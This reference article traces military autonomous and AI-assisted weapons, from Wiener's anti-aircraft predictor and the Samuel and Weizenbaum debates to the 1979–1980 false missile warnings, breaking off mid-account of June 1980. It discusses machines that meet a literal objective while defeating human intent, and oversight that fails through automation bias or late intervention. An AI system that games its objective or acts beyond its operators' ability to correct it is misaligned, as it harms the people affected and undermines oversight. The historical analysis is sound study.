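# Military reliance on autonomous and AI-assisted weapons, and their fatal errors

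## What these weapons are and how they go wrong

Autonomous and AI-assisted weapons are military systems in which a machine does some or all of the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. Armed forces have built them since the 1940s, at first to aim guns at aircraft that flew too fast for human gunners, and later to protect ships from missiles, destroy radars and search intelligence for people and buildings to bomb. Critics have warned for just as long that a machine's mistake could kill people before anyone had time to correct it. The dispute over how far people can trust such systems, for which tasks and on what evidence, grew sharper in 2026, the year of a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

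### Four kinds of system

An automatic defence shoots down missiles, shells or aircraft that are seconds from impact. A typical example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on American warships. According to the U.S. Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. A machine does all this because there is so little time to respond. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes the gun's automated responses as faster than human reactions.

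The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the early 1990s. It is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Whoever launches a Harpy chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular radar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats this as the central feature of autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a person begins the attack by activating the weapon, but the strike is triggered when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature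 of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

The Phalanx is also an autonomous weapon by that definition, and so is a landmine, which contains no AI. Automatic defences still deserve a separate name because their task is so narrow. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and states restricted and then banned many of them because of the harm they did to civilians.

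A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, while a person makes the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and uses image recognition to pick out vehicles and buildings. It alerts users when conditions they have set are met, but it does not fire weapons. The ICRC, which wants new limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that decision support may reduce harm to civilians if people design and use it properly.

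A cyberweapon is a program that damages computers or the equipment they control. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, copied itself from computer to computer and checked each one for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found that arrangement at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. Much like a Harpy, it used a profile to identify its target without an operator. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nevertheless does not cover programs like Stuxnet, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

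### The kill chain and the loop

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American research organisation for air power, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the targeting step, somebody chooses a weapon, weighs the danger to civilians and obtains approval. Engaging means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking what it did.

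*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike aimed at Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 its bombs had left a large crater. American forces captured Hussein alive that December. The crew had struck quickly once diverted, and the bombs had landed where they were aimed, but the attack relied on an hour-old report and hit whoever was there at 3 p.m.

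The four kinds of system enter this chain at different points. A Phalanx runs the whole chain in seconds. A Harpy takes over after people have chosen the area and the kind of target, and does the rest up to impact. Stuxnet did the same inside a computer network. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) finds that decision support is used at several stages, to draw up target lists, track a chosen target, suggest which munition to use and assess the damage afterwards. It can shape an attack long before a weapon is launched, because a ranked list determines which candidates an analyst examines.

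The "loop" terms describe how much a person does within the chain. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop attacks that the machine begins. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks without approval and nobody can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link to an operator, would be out of the loop.

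The same weapon can fall into more than one of these categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. It is also unclear what counts as "selected by an operator", because the Pentagon lets an operator select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after a scout has seen it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected them.

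American doctrine is moving along this scale. In its targeting manual, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon describes current practice as human in the loop and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as quoted by NDTV. Asked about the revision, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These terms describe who can start or stop an attack, but not how much that person knows or whether there is time to act. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

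### Where the errors come from

Engineers and commanders judge mistakes by different standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), following an international vocabulary for software engineering, defines a failure as a system's loss of the ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. The Department of Defense uses a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. A weapon can stay within its specified limits and still produce an unintended engagement, so a list of causes has to include more than system failures.

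Faulty sensing is the most obvious cause of failure. Dust, glare or distance can spoil a reading, and an enemy will deliberately try to spoil it with decoys, jamming (drowning a signal in noise) or spoofing (sending a false one). The ICRC argues that this makes such weapons inherently less reliable in war than similar technology in peacetime, when far fewer people are trying to interfere with it.

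Stale or wrong data can mislead a system whose sensors work perfectly. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after a clinic has moved in, an accurate missile will hit the clinic. Flaws in training data are harder to see. A recognition program learns from examples, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that such programs can perform very well on material like their examples and falter in new surroundings. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. For this reason, Wood and colleagues are skeptical of the advertised training of a South Korean anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 image frames. One can't judge that training by the number of images without knowing which terrain, weather and vehicles they cover.

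A specification error occurs when a machine follows its instructions but causes harm because those instructions did not match what people wanted. Better sensors or cleaner code do not prevent such errors. For example, designers of Israel's Lavender system reportedly treated frequent changes of address as one sign of membership in an armed group. Nobody wants to attack people for moving often, but families who have fled their homes may match that sign too.

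Software faults are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong unit or a clock that drifts. Once found, they are easier to fix than a bad specification, but every copy of the program has the same fault, and a fix can break something else. The Pentagon's directive therefore calls for new tests after software changes to confirm that safety features still work.

Operators can also misread the system. They may take a tentative identification for a confirmed one, or believe that the system is waiting for approval when it is not. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) notes that people easily put highly autonomous systems to uses the designers never intended. Under pressure, soldiers can end up choosing which houses to bomb with a tool designed for choosing which houses to watch.

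The last cause is unforeseen interaction between systems that may each behave well alone. Suppose one program marks a car as suspicious, and a second program uses that mark to raise the score of the house where the car parks. An analyst who sees both results will count one piece of evidence twice. The ICRC also lists interactions with the enemy's weapons, which no developer can test in advance, and doubts that a commander could reasonably predict the combined behaviour of complex swarms.

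Several of these causes involve no faulty component. In a hypothetical case, a commander activates a weapon at noon to attack military trucks of a certain shape in a valley that is empty of civilians. At two o'clock, villagers flee through the valley in an abandoned army truck. The camera measures the truck's shape correctly, the software matches it to the target profile, and the missile hits the truck. An inspection would find no defect, because the mistake was to assume that the shape would still indicate a military target two hours later. The ICRC therefore wants commanders to assess, before activation, every strike the weapon could make while it is active, which is feasible only if they limit the area, the duration and the types of target.

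### False positives and base rates

Recognition systems also make mistakes at a rate that their designers know and accept. They can mark something as a lawful target when it is not (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). In an autonomous weapon, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes, while in a decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, it does harm only if a person believes and acts on it.

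How many of a system's flags are wrong depends on three numbers. The detection rate, s, is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of non-targets that it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. Out of N people, Np are real targets, and the system flags sNp of them. The other N(1 − p) are not targets, and it flags fN(1 − p) of those. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels out:

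share of flagged items that are real targets = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a system examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) are real targets. It detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 targets and misses 100, but also flags 4,950 of the other 99,000 people. About 85% of its 5,850 flags are wrong.

Somebody could honestly describe this system as "90% accurate", meaning that it detects 90% of real targets. One could even call it 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly. (A program that never flagged anyone would score 99% on that measure.) What a commander needs to know is the chance that a flagged person is a real target, and that is 15%. The base rate does most of the work, as the same system shows when the population changes:

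| Real targets among those examined | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

People tend to overlook this. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on detecting structural damage from images, calls the mistake the base rate fallacy and gives the familiar medical example, in which even a very accurate test for a rare disease produces many false alarms.

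An automatic system's flags are more likely to be correct in military tasks where real targets are common among the things it checks. An object that flies at a warship at missile speed in wartime is quite likely to be a missile, so an automatic defence starts from a high base rate, though mistaking an airliner for a missile would still be a catastrophe. A search through a city's population for members of an armed group starts from a low base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the invented system would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. Its designers could do this by requiring stronger evidence for each flag, but the system would then miss more real targets. The Pentagon's directive openly accepts this trade-off. It calls for an "acceptable" level of unintended engagements and states that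 this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

A second check can help a great deal if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Suppose such a reviewer examines all 5,850 flagged people, with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate as the machine. The reviewer would confirm 810 of the real targets and about 250 of the others, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. A reviewer who sees only the data that misled the machine, or who has twenty seconds per person and tends to agree with the machine, will confirm many more of the 4,950 people wrongly flagged.

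## Warnings from Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, 1940 to 1976

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the first to argue that armed forces could lose the ability to correct their machines in time. He had worked on weapons himself. On September 20, 1940, while Germany was bombing Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, asking for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use" (quoted in Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). By December he had a government contract to study how to improve the aim of anti-aircraft guns.

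### The anti-aircraft predictor

A heavy shell took 20 seconds or more to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the bomber would be when the shell arrived. An aircraft flying at 300 miles per hour covers about 2,900 yards in 20 seconds, so a one-degree error in its estimated heading puts the shell about 50 yards to one side. Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), one of his final reports on the project.

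The predictors then in use assumed the target flew in a straight line. They estimated its velocity, multiplied that by the shell's time of flight and added the result to the target's present position. But the operators tracking the aircraft made errors, and even a pilot trying to fly straight drifted in rough air.

Wiener's first idea was an electrical circuit that would predict the signal fed into it. He simulated the circuit on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer. The circuit predicted straight flight very well but overshot enormously whenever the target turned. A less sensitive circuit was more stable but less accurate. Wiener concluded that every predictor had to compromise between accuracy and stability, and he turned to statistics to find the best compromise.

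His statistical method started from a record of the target's position, taken once a second. From that record he and his engineer, Julian Bigelow, calculated autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series of numbers resembles the same series a few seconds later. They used these to find a set of weights, w, for the latest position and the ten before it:

predicted position at time n + 20 = w₀xₙ + w₁xₙ₋₁ + ... + w₁₀xₙ₋₁₀

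Here xₙ is the position at second n. The weights were the ones that made the average squared error as small as possible. Wiener compared the results with a much simpler "memory-point" method, which draws a line from the position ten seconds ago to the present one and extends it for another 20 seconds:

predicted position at time n + 20 = xₙ + 2(xₙ − xₙ₋₁₀) = 3xₙ − 2xₙ₋₁₀

The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, supplied recordings of two flights, numbered 303 and 304. Wiener calculated his weights from flight 303. On that flight, the statistical prediction was closer than the simple method in 90 of 134 cases, but it scored only 43 hits to the simple method's 41. On flight 304, with the same weights, it scored 48 hits and the simple method scored 53.

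In January 1943 Wiener reported on a stronger version that was no longer limited to ten seconds of past data. It used statistics from both flights to correct the sideways errors of a straight-line method associated with Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories.

| Method | Hits on flight 303 | Hits on flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| Straight line from the position 10 seconds earlier | 22 | 55 |
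| Straight line with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

Part of the trouble was that Wiener measured success by squared error. He chose it because he could handle it mathematically, and he acknowledged its faults. Squaring gives the most weight to the largest misses, but a shell that bursts 100 yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away. Cutting a miss from 800 yards to 400 greatly improves the score but still destroys no aircraft. On flight 303 the method reduced the squared error, as intended, and gained two hits. This was a harmless case of what the previous section called specification error, though Wiener did not describe it that way.

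The result on flight 304 suggests another weakness, because weights fitted to one flight worked less well on the next. Wiener wrote that a prediction method was justified only if it also worked on new flights, and that designers would need recordings of tens of flights, and probably hundreds. He thought the biggest obstacle was that an aircraft could change course while the shell was in the air. He considered prediction hopeless if the pilot was deliberately dodging at 10,000 feet or more. He advised making long-range predictors quicker to produce and simpler to use instead of refining them further.

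The machine was impressive when predicting a very short time ahead. In a laboratory test, a person tried to follow a guide light across a wall with a second light, using controls that Bigelow had made deliberately awkward, and the circuit predicted the person's movements. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of wartime control engineering, describes a demonstration in July 1942 in which George Stibitz, who supervised the project, operated the device and felt that it was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, the head of the government's fire-control section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The historian Peter Galison, interviewed in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), says that Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, while the guns needed predictions up to 20 seconds ahead.

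Weaver's section ended the contract in January 1943. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the Army could not wait for Wiener's machine and chose a simpler one from Bell Laboratories. A more basic reason may be that, by Wiener's own figures, his method was no better than a simple one at hitting aircraft. By November 1942 even Bigelow thought it had no practical use in fire control. Mindell is not sure that this fully explains the decision, since the work cost only about $30,000 and Weaver admired the theory. He wonders whether Wiener fitted in badly with the committee, but found no documents to confirm it.

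The project led Wiener to see the pilot, the gunner, the gun and the aircraft as parts of one system, in which each part adjusts to information about what the others have just done. Engineers call this feedback, and the idea shaped his later warnings. Others in the fire-control program had similar ideas. Mindell quotes a letter of May 1941 in which the engineer Harold Hazen proposed studying the human operator as one more component of the control system. After the war Wiener made feedback the centre of a new field, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

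### The refusal to share missile research

Soon after the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime report on prediction. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that supplying scientific information was not necessarily innocent. The scientists who built the atomic bomb, he wrote, had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He also believed that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home, and that possessing them would encourage "the tragic insolence of the military mind".

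Wiener admitted that his refusal was a formality, because the company could get the report elsewhere. But he promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he circulated the letter so that other scientists could decide what they would do.

Wiener's forecast about missiles was wrong. Guided missiles have since sunk warships and shot down aircraft, and guidance has let air forces attack a single building where bombers of the 1940s destroyed whole districts. Wiener was also not a pacifist during the war. Mindell notes that he suggested filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and proposed ways to set fire to forests and crops. The letter is mainly about who controls a weapon, so it would apply equally to a missile that never malfunctioned. AI companies later faced the same question when they set limits on military use of their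 models.

### Learning machines and push-button war

In December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture on the behaviour of machines themselves, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it or change its course.

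Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and picks the move with the highest total. Anyone who finds a trick that beats such a program can use it every time. A learning program also keeps a record of its games. From time to time it works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat Samuel. Samuel had chosen the quantities and the method of learning, but he could not foresee the strategy the program would develop.

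Wiener's next premise was that a machine can act much faster than people can work out what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. He accepted that people might be able to understand any machine they built, given enough time, but their criticism would be useless if it came after the damage. He gave the example of a car that has already hit a wall by the time its driver reacts.

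Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". Samuel's program could learn from many games of checkers, but a machine could not learn from a series of nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. Weapons also changed so quickly that the lessons would be out of date. The designers would therefore have to train the machines on war games, which armies already used to train their commanders.

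A war game needs rules for deciding who has won, and Wiener's last premise was that these rules might not match what a country wants. In an invented example, the designers award 10 points for every enemy missile base destroyed and deduct 5 for every city their own side loses. A plan that destroys 20 bases and loses 30 cities earns 200 points and loses 150, so it wins by 50. The machine has added correctly, but the designers left out a rule that a side losing 30 cities cannot win. Wiener warned that a machine trained in this way could win a nominal victory on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including national survival.

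Learning makes this harder to prevent. The designers of the invented game could spot the problem with the cities and raise the penalty, but they can correct only the problems they notice. A learning machine may well find a strategy that nobody thought to rule out. Wiener concluded that if the machine's action is also too fast to interrupt and impossible to undo, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

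Wiener's argument is conditional. It establishes that winning a war game is poor evidence that a machine is fit to fight a war, but it does not prove that every war-game machine would choose disaster. A government could also escape the conclusion by using the machine only to suggest plans that people then study without time pressure. Wiener had little evidence that anyone was building such a machine, and wrote only that automatic devices without the ability to learn were "probably already in use" in this field. Researchers have since tested part of his concern directly by having language models play war games.

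### Why an off switch may not help

Wiener warned that a person standing by to turn off a fast machine might not realize until too late that they should. He compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and the nerves that move them may be sound, but who no longer gets the sensations that tell a healthy person where their limbs are. The patient is strong enough to stand but falls because they cannot feel that they are starting to fall. Wiener thought ataxia could be as disabling as paralysis.

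To prevent a wrongful attack, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene and act before the weapon hits, and a switch helps only with the last step.

A machine does not have to be fast in absolute terms to cause harm before someone stops it. Wiener described a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner has enough time to stop production but does not have the sales figures when he needs them.

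The medical comparison also suggests a remedy that Wiener did not develop. People with this kind of ataxia can often stay upright by watching their feet, because sight replaces the missing feedback from their limbs. Information from a source other than the weapon, such as an observer who can see the target, could likewise help a weapon's operator. It would have to arrive in time, which would require a weapon that is slow enough or that the operator can delay.

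### Wishes, war games and responsibility

Wiener had written about these dangers for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He distinguished machines that cannot learn, which carry out their instructions literally, from machines that can, whose decisions may differ from those people would have made. He advised people to examine the rules followed by a machine that cannot learn before letting it determine anyone's conduct. He thought people could not get rid of their responsibility by handing it to either kind of machine.

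Wiener returned to the subject in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. A man from their son's factory then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering them £200. The magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Wiener expected automation to be just as literal. If a machine plays a war game to win, it will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

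The book also explains why a nuclear war game would probably be a bad one. War games had always lagged behind real war, but in the past veterans could correct them. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so in Wiener's view there were no experts in it. Estimates of deaths from hunger, disease and the collapse of society were guesswork. He thought the guesses would lean towards national survival, because people who predicted it could present themselves as patriots, while admirals, generals and missile companies stood to lose their purpose or their market if nuclear war made no sense. Such people, he wrote, would ask for the £200 and forget to mention that the son should survive.

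Wiener suspected that some officials would want the machine to decide because that would relieve them of blame. He compared this with giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that each member can believe somebody else fired the fatal shot. An official who launched a nuclear attack on a machine's advice could ease their conscience in the same way, especially if they did not understand the machine and considered it objective.

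He also had little faith in fail-safe devices. A fail-safe makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself of water instead of bursting. This works well for faults that engineers have anticipated, but it does little against a danger that nobody has recognised. A badly scored war game is dangerous even when every part works.

Even so, Wiener wanted people and computers to work together. He suggested that a translation program could offer several versions of a sentence for an expert translator to choose from, and that a medical program could pick out useful signs and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. He wanted people to step in while there were still alternatives to compare, not merely to check a finished answer. This is close to the best argument for today's military decision-support systems. But it relies on an expert who can recognise a bad answer, and Wiener ended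 his discussion by reminding readers that atomic war had no experts. By the same reasoning, a human reviewer should be most useful where people have plenty of experience and soon learn whether they were right. Aiming at aircraft comes much closer to this than planning a nuclear war, because every shot gives a result.

Wiener still had little evidence about real military plans. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was toying with the idea of letting learning machines choose the moment to launch. This was a reason to ask questions, but hardly evidence that either country was doing it.

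### Arthur Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program was Wiener's best example, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that has not been put into it, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

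Arthur Samuel's reply is a good answer to some of what Wiener wrote. Wiener's 1960 paper compares intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and repeats the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would take control of mankind. Wiener had not shown that a checkers program wanted anything. Arthur Samuel's position also leaves responsibility with people, as Wiener thought it should.

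Samuel's objection weakens the argument about war much less, because that argument does not require the machine to have a will. In the invented war game, the machine sacrifices 30 cities because the programmers' rules reward it for doing so. Samuel could correctly say that the machine's apparent intentions come entirely from the programmers, which is what worried Wiener.

Samuel and Wiener meant different things by what is "put in" to a machine that learns. Samuel meant that the output follows from the program and the data. Wiener agreed that this was true in one sense, but argued in *God and Golem, Inc.* that the programmer had not necessarily foreseen the output. If Samuel had foreseen everything his checkers program would do, he should have had no trouble beating it, yet for a time it beat him rather consistently. Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again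 after some instruction and practice. An amateur who loses to his own program can study the game and play again, but he would not have that chance with a machine that launched missiles.

The argument about speed does not depend on whether a machine has intentions. A missile that follows its program exactly can still arrive before anyone has understood the mistake. Samuel's exception for occasional malfunctions also matters a great deal here, since a single malfunction could start a nuclear war.

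Samuel did not change his mind. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) described the field as neither a myth nor a threat to man. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified because computers had contributed so much to human progress. That was a fair comment on automation in general, but the usefulness of office computers does not show whether a learning machine could safely control nuclear weapons.

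In the same comments, Samuel noted that Wiener had badly underestimated computers. In 1952 Wiener had expected them to remain far simpler than the brain, but by 1981 engineers were close to putting a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. In another draft of the comments, Samuel added that Wiener would have worried far more if he had foreseen these advances.

### Joseph Weizenbaum and the programs nobody understood

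Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that one of Wiener's fears had already come true in ordinary programs that did not learn. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words from what a person typed and turning them into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in ELIZA even though it understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs for treatment. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew partly out of that experience.

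Weizenbaum's argument about military systems starts from the way people build large programs. A team writes the first version over several years. Other programmers then add features and repair faults, often without knowing why the earlier parts work as they do. By the time an organisation depends on the program, most of the original authors have gone, and no person or small group can explain the whole program. A limit that someone chose for a trial may still determine which reports reach a commander long after everyone has forgotten the trial.

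Weizenbaum concluded that if nobody understands a program, nobody knows the criteria behind the decisions that depend on it, so nobody can properly challenge those decisions. He also concluded that such a program becomes very hard to correct, because any large change might stop it working altogether. People add to it and come to rely on it more. Wiener had worried that people would understand such systems too late, but Weizenbaum thought they might never understand them.

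Weizenbaum wrote that during the Vietnam War, officers who had no idea what went on inside their computers effectively let them decide which hamlets to bomb and which areas held enough Viet Cong guerrillas to be declared free-fire zones, where American forces faced few restrictions on shooting. The computers accepted only machine-readable data, much of it from other computers, so a local officer's doubts about a report would not have fitted the format.

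These would now be called decision-support systems, since an officer still gave the order. Whether the computers "effectively chose" the hamlets depends on how often officers rejected the results and what else they knew about each place. Weizenbaum did not supply such figures, so his account is more useful for understanding how responsibility can be lost than for estimating how often it was.

Weizenbaum's other example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970. The military kept false records that placed the raids in South Vietnam, and in 1973 the Pentagon gave the Senate a classified account of the bombing that omitted the Cambodian raids. Weizenbaum wrote that officials had set up the Pentagon's computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones, and that senior people allowed to see the secret printouts believed them because they came from a computer. He noted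 that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had complained of people becoming slaves to computers.

But the Cambodian records are a poor example of a program that nobody understood, because the information was false before any computer processed it. Hal Knight, a former Air Force major who had worked at a radar site that guided the bombers, told a Senate committee in 1973 that he had burned the papers showing the real targets and passed on false coordinates. Moorer blamed the computers, which understated the responsibility of the people who had decided to deceive Congress.

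John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent in a review the year it came out. A practical objection to the argument about understanding is that nobody understands every part of an airliner either. Passengers can reasonably trust it because different specialists understand different parts, engineers test the whole aircraft, and investigators find out why others have crashed. A bombing program could earn some trust in the same way if people regularly checked what its targets had really been. Officers destroyed the records that would have made such a check possible for the Cambodian raids.

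## False missile warnings and the dispute over Star Wars software, 1979 to 1987

The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 are much better documented than the wartime computers Weizenbaum described, because officials could compare what the screens had shown with what the sensors had detected. In the American warning system, satellites and radars watched for missiles, computers analysed the data and passed it on, and officers at several command posts decided what it meant. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack, sent its results from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

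The officers had little time, because a missile would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union and about 9 to 12 from a submarine near the American coast. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) gave these estimates. To avoid acting on an error by one sensor, the officers looked for two kinds of evidence, a practice called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars later track the missile. Something harmless might cause a false alarm in either system, but it is unlikely to do so in both at once.

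### Test data on the live screens, November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, forwarded the memo with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the total on the screens at 1,400 missiles. The attack looked convincing because it came from a test scenario. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), it had all the marks of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

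Officers at SAC and the Pentagon were able to find the error because some sensors also sent data directly to them, bypassing NORAD's computers. They could not have found it from the pattern on the screen alone. Within 60 seconds, they noticed that the data did not match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

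By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a newspaper report of a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

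Technicians were running software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Newspapers blamed the false warning on someone loading the wrong tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the Air Force had accepted the computer system in September 1979 despite its known deficiencies.

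The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He wrote privately that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A failed chip, June 3, 1980

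In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the false alarm of June 3, 1980, for the Senate Armed Services Committee. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, a screen at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the crews on alert to their aircraft to start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the screen showed land-based Soviet missiles on the way, and after a while a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

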